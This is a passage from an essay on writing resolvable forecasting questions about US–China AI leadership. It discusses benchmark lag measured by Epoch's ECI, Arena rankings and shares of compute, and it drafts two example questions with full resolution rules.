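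| Plan for changes to the source | "If the scores change, the resolver will adjust them." | "Take every score from the table online on the reading date. If Epoch AI has withdrawn the index, use the last archived table from the previous three months. If there is none, cancel the question." |
| Name a judge | "The author will settle disputes." | "Three named judges with no money on the outcome will settle disputes by majority vote within 30 days." |

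The right measure usually depends on the decision it will inform. A company that wants a model to build websites could reasonably use Arena's front-end ranking, and in July it would have been right to say that China was ahead. A bank worried about attacks on its software should look at the cybersecurity tests. A government reviewing its chip controls needs to know whether Chinese developers are falling further behind, so it needs a measure of their lag in months.

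Resolution criteria need dates as well as a named source, because sources change. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in July, then released a new version of its index on 6 August that uses different AI models to mark some of the answers. UK AISI and CAISI updated their assessment of Kimi K3 on 12 August, three weeks after publishing it.

A question should also set a date for reading the source that is later than the date it asks about. When scaling01 compared the two countries just after Kimi K3 came out, Epoch AI had no score for the model, so scaling01 calculated one from the few results available. Arena lists a new model only after enough people have voted on it, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026). A gap of a month or two gives evaluators time to test the newest models.

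Professional question writers make mistakes with dates too. CSET-foretell, a forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how many H-1B work visas the United States would grant to five large technology companies in fiscal year 2022. The question gave the period as September 2021 through October 2022, which is 14 months. The fiscal year ran from October 2021 through September 2022.

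Resolution criteria should say how to assign a model to a country. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If the criteria assign each model to its ultimate parent company's country, these models count as American. For a joint venture, the writer can use the majority owner's country and count the model for neither side if no owner has a majority.

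Resolution criteria should include a rule for models built on foreign weights. If the question is about who can build frontier models, the model should count for the country of whoever did the original training, so a Texan firm's legal version of GLM-5 would count as Chinese. If the question is about who profits from AI, the same model should count as American. Rented compute can similarly be counted for the country where the chips are or the country of the company using them. In ChinaTalk's count, that choice changes China's share of the world's compute from 9% to 14%.

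"Open-weight" is a poor substitute for "Chinese", although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October. Neither figure would measure China's lag if an American company released the best open-weight model, or if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their weights.

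Counting only publicly released models makes a question easier to settle, because outsiders can test them. But "released" can mean several things. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 from 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April without offering it to the public. If "released" means that any paying customer could use the model, Kimi K3 was released on 16 July and Mythos Preview doesn't count.

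Resolution criteria should state how large a lead must be to count. In mid-October, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's overall ranking with 1,525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1,507. 杨 treats scores within the margin of error as ties, so a gap that small may not mean much. Epoch AI's new method lets the writer set a better margin, a minimum probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. If the criteria required 90%, Astra would lead Fable 5.1 but not Opus 5.5. The writer should also offer "too close to call" as an outcome, because otherwise a near-tie will count as a clear no.

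Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* shows how hard it is to plan for changes to a source. Its rules use the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes its method. But if the meaning of the scores changes, the resolver may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous, so forecasters have to guess how one person will make the adjustment.

Epoch AI says it may revisit the two fixed points of its ECI scale, and that a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models arrive. The new method, explained in Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. A one-point shift could decide whether a model reaches 170, but it will rarely reverse the order of two models separated by a clear margin. Questions that compare models within one table are therefore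 safer than questions about a particular score.

If the best models scored near 100% on almost every benchmark, their ECI scores could also no longer show reliably which was ahead. Adding new benchmarks reduces this risk, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including old and new versions of FrontierMath. A question tied to a single benchmark is riskier. Of the eight benchmarks in Epoch AI's October reviews, one passed, three were flawed, and four had too little published information to judge.

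Judges should decide only what the written rules leave open. An AI system could make the first decision and leave appeals to people. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models both to write questions and to resolve them.

### Four ways to combine measures

A writer who doesn't want to rely on one measure can combine several. In July 2026, the four main designs would have worked as follows.

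| Design | Answer for July 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | No on the ECI, yes on Arena's front-end ranking | Ignores everything else |
| Weighted index | Depends on the weights | Hides the disagreement inside one score |
| At least five of eight measures | No, because China leads on three | Treats narrow and huge leads alike |
| A cluster of separate questions | Three yes and five no | Gives no single answer |

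A single measure is best for a narrow decision. A weighted index suits a broad decision only if people agree on the weights beforehand, because a small change in the weights can reverse the result. In the miniature index of investment, Arena ratings and robots, moving one weight from 33% to 36% reversed the result.

A "k of n" rule, which requires a country to lead on at least k of n measures, avoids weights, but the result still depends on k. China would have counted as leading in July if k had been three out of eight. The rule also gives Kimi K3's 3% lead on Arena as much influence as China's sixfold lead in patents.

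This kind of rule is also hard to forecast. Suppose each of the eight measures has a 40% chance of favouring China. The chance that at least five favour China is about 17% if the measures are independent, and 40% if they always move together. Four of the eight July rows tested the same Chinese model, so the measures were partly correlated, but few forecasters could say how strongly.

Splitting a broad question into several separate ones usually works best, because readers can see where the two countries differ and apply their own priorities. But this also makes it easy to quote only the convenient answers, so the author should publish the full list of questions before any of them closes.

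### Choosing the questions in a cluster

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wrote with Barbara Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions". He proposed instead asking clusters of short-term questions that are easy to settle and whose answers, taken together, would make one side of a larger debate more plausible.

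*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes how CSET tried a simplified version on Foretell, its forecasting site. CSET wrote three scenarios for 2025, which differed in whether US-China tensions rose and whether the AI industry boomed. It broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose measures for each, such as trade between the two countries. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted the values of those measures.

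Page and colleagues compared each forecast with a projection from past data. The forecasters expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The projection's 95% interval was $156 billion wide, so the "trend departure" was 142/156, or about 0.9. Dividing by the interval's width puts dollars and visas on the same scale. A large departure means that forecasters expect a result that past data wouldn't suggest.

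The four measures of tension had departures of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace a tenth, raised the average to 0.8. Both results point to rising tension. Page and colleagues didn't combine the predictors into a score for each scenario, because the choice of predictors and weights would have added errors without adding insight. For example, the departure for remote software jobs was 5.2, several times larger than any other, so it would have dominated an average.

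The same approach would work for national leadership in AI. China's average lag on the ECI has been six to seven months, so a crowd forecast of either two or 12 months for the end of 2027 would be a large departure. A question only about which country is ahead would miss the change to 12 months, because the United States would still lead.

In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger programme that supports American government policy, according to CSET. In a later trial, CSET brought crowd forecasts into a debate among experts and policymakers, because forecasts alone lack the context that shows why they matter.

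The CSET method leaves the choice of questions to its authors. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find the most informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three highly skilled general forecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

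A question scores well on this test if the expected change in opinion is large. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China will have the stronger AI industry in 2035, and a 20% chance that the Chinese lag will be four months or less at the end of 2027. If the lag is that short, she will raise her 2035 estimate to 50%; otherwise she will lower it to 25%. Her expected change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

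She also gives a 30% chance that a Chinese model will be first on Arena's text ranking on the last day of 2027. A Chinese model in first place would raise her 2035 estimate only to 32%, and the opposite result would lower it to about 29%. The expected change is about 1.2 points, and the expected change from the lag question is nearly seven times as large.

In the extinction study, the questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight people made the forecasts, and the study didn't concern national competition, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. The method also took more than 20 expert interviews, but a smaller version, with one or two questions from each of a few interviews, would still help a question writer who might otherwise choose whatever measure is easiest to look up.

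### Precision and fidelity

Making a question more precise usually takes it further from what people originally wanted to know.

| Question | Would two judges agree? | Closeness to the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Is China ahead in AI?" | Often not | Identical |
| "Do at least seven of ten named experts say that China is ahead?" | Yes, after the experts have voted | Close, though each expert may mean something different |
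| "Is China's average lag on the ECI four months or less?" | Nearly always | Covers the capability of public models only |
| "Is a Chinese model first on Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December?" | Always | Covers one ranking at one moment |

The last row is very appealing because regularly updated data make questions easy to write and settle. According to Bosse and colleagues, earlier efforts to automate question writing relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety and usefulness of the questions. The third row is often a good compromise because, although it loses some of the meaning of "ahead", a forecaster can say exactly which part is lost.

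### A model question on the lag

*What will the average lag of Chinese AI models behind American ones be in December 2027: four months or less, more than four but less than nine months, or nine months or more?*

- **Purpose.** The answer will help a government decide in spring 2028 whether to keep its chip controls.
- **Measure.** For each day in December 2027, find the highest ECI of any Chinese model released by that day. Then find the earliest release date of an American model with an equal or higher ECI. The day's lag is the time between that release date and the day itself, or zero if no American model scores as high. The answer is the average of the 31 daily lags, with a month counted as 30.44 days.
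- **Source.** Use the central scores in Epoch AI's general ECI table at 12:00 UTC on 1 March 2028 for every model, including old ones.
- **Release.** A model counts from the first day when any paying customer could use it or anyone could download it. Models open only to staff or invited partners don't count.
- **Country.** A model belongs to the country where its developer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters on the release date. China includes Hong Kong and Macau. A joint venture belongs to its majority owner's country, or to neither country if it has no majority owner. A model built on another organisation's weights belongs to the country of the organisation that first trained them. The location of the chips makes no difference, and neither does training on another model's answers.
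- **Changes to the source.** Changes to the ECI's scale, method or benchmarks don't affect these rules. If the table lacks a score for a model in the top five of Artificial Analysis's index on 31 December 2027, read it again on 1 June 2028 and ignore any model still missing. If Epoch AI has withdrawn the table, use the last archived version from after 31 December 2027. If there is none, cancel the question.
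- **Judges.** Three people, named when the question opens and with no money on the outcome, will decide by majority vote within 30 days any point that these rules leave open.

The rules use a monthly average because the lag on a single day depends heavily on when companies release models. The lag fell from 7.1 months on 15 July 2026 to 4.4 months the next day, when Kimi K3 came out.

Applied to July 2026, with the scores Epoch AI published in September, the rules give an average lag of 5.7 months and the middle outcome. For the first 15 days the best Chinese score was just below that of GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and the lag averaged 6.9 months. After Kimi K3's release it averaged 4.6 months. The outcome survives most reasonable changes to the rules or the scores:

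| Change | Lag (months) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | Middle |
| Kimi K3 at the top of its 90% interval | 4.9 | Middle |
| Kimi K3 at the bottom of its interval, or missing from the table | 7.1 | Middle |
| Kimi K3 counted from 27 July, the planned date for its weights | 6.7 | Middle |
| Lag counted from the last American record the Chinese model had matched | 6.5 | Middle |
| Artificial Analysis's index instead of the ECI, 31 July only | 1.7 | Four months or less |

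The last row shows why the criteria don't use Artificial Analysis's index as the fallback. The index measures a different mix of skills, so switching to it would change the answer even if nothing had changed in either country. The accusation that Moonshot had copied American models wouldn't have delayed the result, because training on another model's answers doesn't matter under the rules.

The outcome is still uncertain. If no Chinese model passes Kimi K3's score before the end of 2026, the average lag for December 2026 will be 9.4 months, which falls in the top category.

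### A model question on compute

*Will China have received at least 20% of the world's new AI compute between 1 January 2022 and 31 December 2027?*

- **Purpose.** The answer will show whether chip controls are keeping AI chips out of China.
- **Measure.** Add up the AI chips delivered to China or made and kept there, in H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed, and divide by the world total for the same period. Don't subtract chips that have stopped working.
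- **Source.** Use the central estimate in the first edition of Epoch AI's chip-imports data that covers all of 2027. If Epoch AI gives only a range, use its midpoint.
- **Country.** A chip counts where it is, whoever owns or uses it. Chips that Chinese companies rent or own abroad don't count, and foreign companies' chips in China do. China includes Hong Kong and Macau. Smuggled chips count for China if Epoch AI's estimate assigns them there.
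- **Changes to the source.** Later revisions don't change the result. If Epoch AI publishes no suitable edition by 31 December 2028, take the median of all estimates that use the same definition and publish their methods. If there are fewer than two, cancel the question.
- **Judges.** The same rule applies as for the question on the lag.

On the data for 2026 the answer is no, because China had received about 10%, half the threshold. Ordinary errors are therefore unlikely to change the answer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At roughly $30,000 per H100-equivalent, that would buy 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about half a percentage point of the world total in April 2026.

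| Estimate of China's share | Share | At least 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's deliveries since 2022 | About 10% | No |
| The same, with the Malaysian chips moved to China | About 10.5% | No |
| ChinaTalk's count, chips inside China, upper limit | 15% | No |
| ChinaTalk's count, with rented chips | 14% | No |
| ChinaTalk's count, with rented chips, upper limit | 24% | Yes |
| The Chinese state institute's "intelligent computing capacity" | 39% | Yes |

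A question on all the compute that Chinese companies use would therefore need a higher threshold. It would also need a judge to weigh private evidence, because cloud companies don't publish the share of their compute that Chinese customers use. The location rule is easier to apply, but it can't capture the effect of American curbs on rented chips, so a set of questions on chip controls should include a separate one about renting.

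China's share would reach 20% only with a big change. Worldwide compute deliveries have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 2027 will account for about 60% of all compute delivered since 2022. If China still has 10% at the end of 2026, it would need about 27% of the compute delivered in 2027.

### Forecasting the number or the thing

Such questions resolve on a metric that only partly measures leadership. A Chinese company could shorten the lag by training its models for the benchmarks in the ECI, so an average lag of four months in December 2027 might mean that China had caught up, or only that its models had become better at those benchmarks.

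People answering a vague question still rely on metrics. Axios supported its July announcement with Arena's rankings, but it had no stated rule, so no later evidence could have settled whether it was right. With a stated metric, forecasters can at least find out that they were wrong.

Forecasters can also estimate how well the metric tracks what they care about. The analyst who expects a stronger Chinese AI industry in 2035 would put the chance of that at 50% if the benchmark lag turns out to be short and 25% if it turns out to be long. Somebody who thinks benchmarks are meaningless would give the same probability either way. Their disagreement is then about how test scores relate to industrial strength, which they can investigate, rather than about what "ahead" means.

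A question writer can check that link directly by pairing the precise question with a vaguer one. For instance, ten named experts could vote in 2030 on which country was ahead at the end of 2027. If their votes repeatedly contradicted the lag, later questions should use another measure. The experts would know what happened after 2027, which might affect their judgement, so their vote would be an imperfect check on the metric.

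Some kinds of leadership have no usable metric. If the decision depends on what governments can do with secret models, no public ranking can settle it, and a question about Arena would be misleading. The writer should instead ask about something observable that secret models might cause, such as a publicly attributed cyberattack, and state how weak the connection is.
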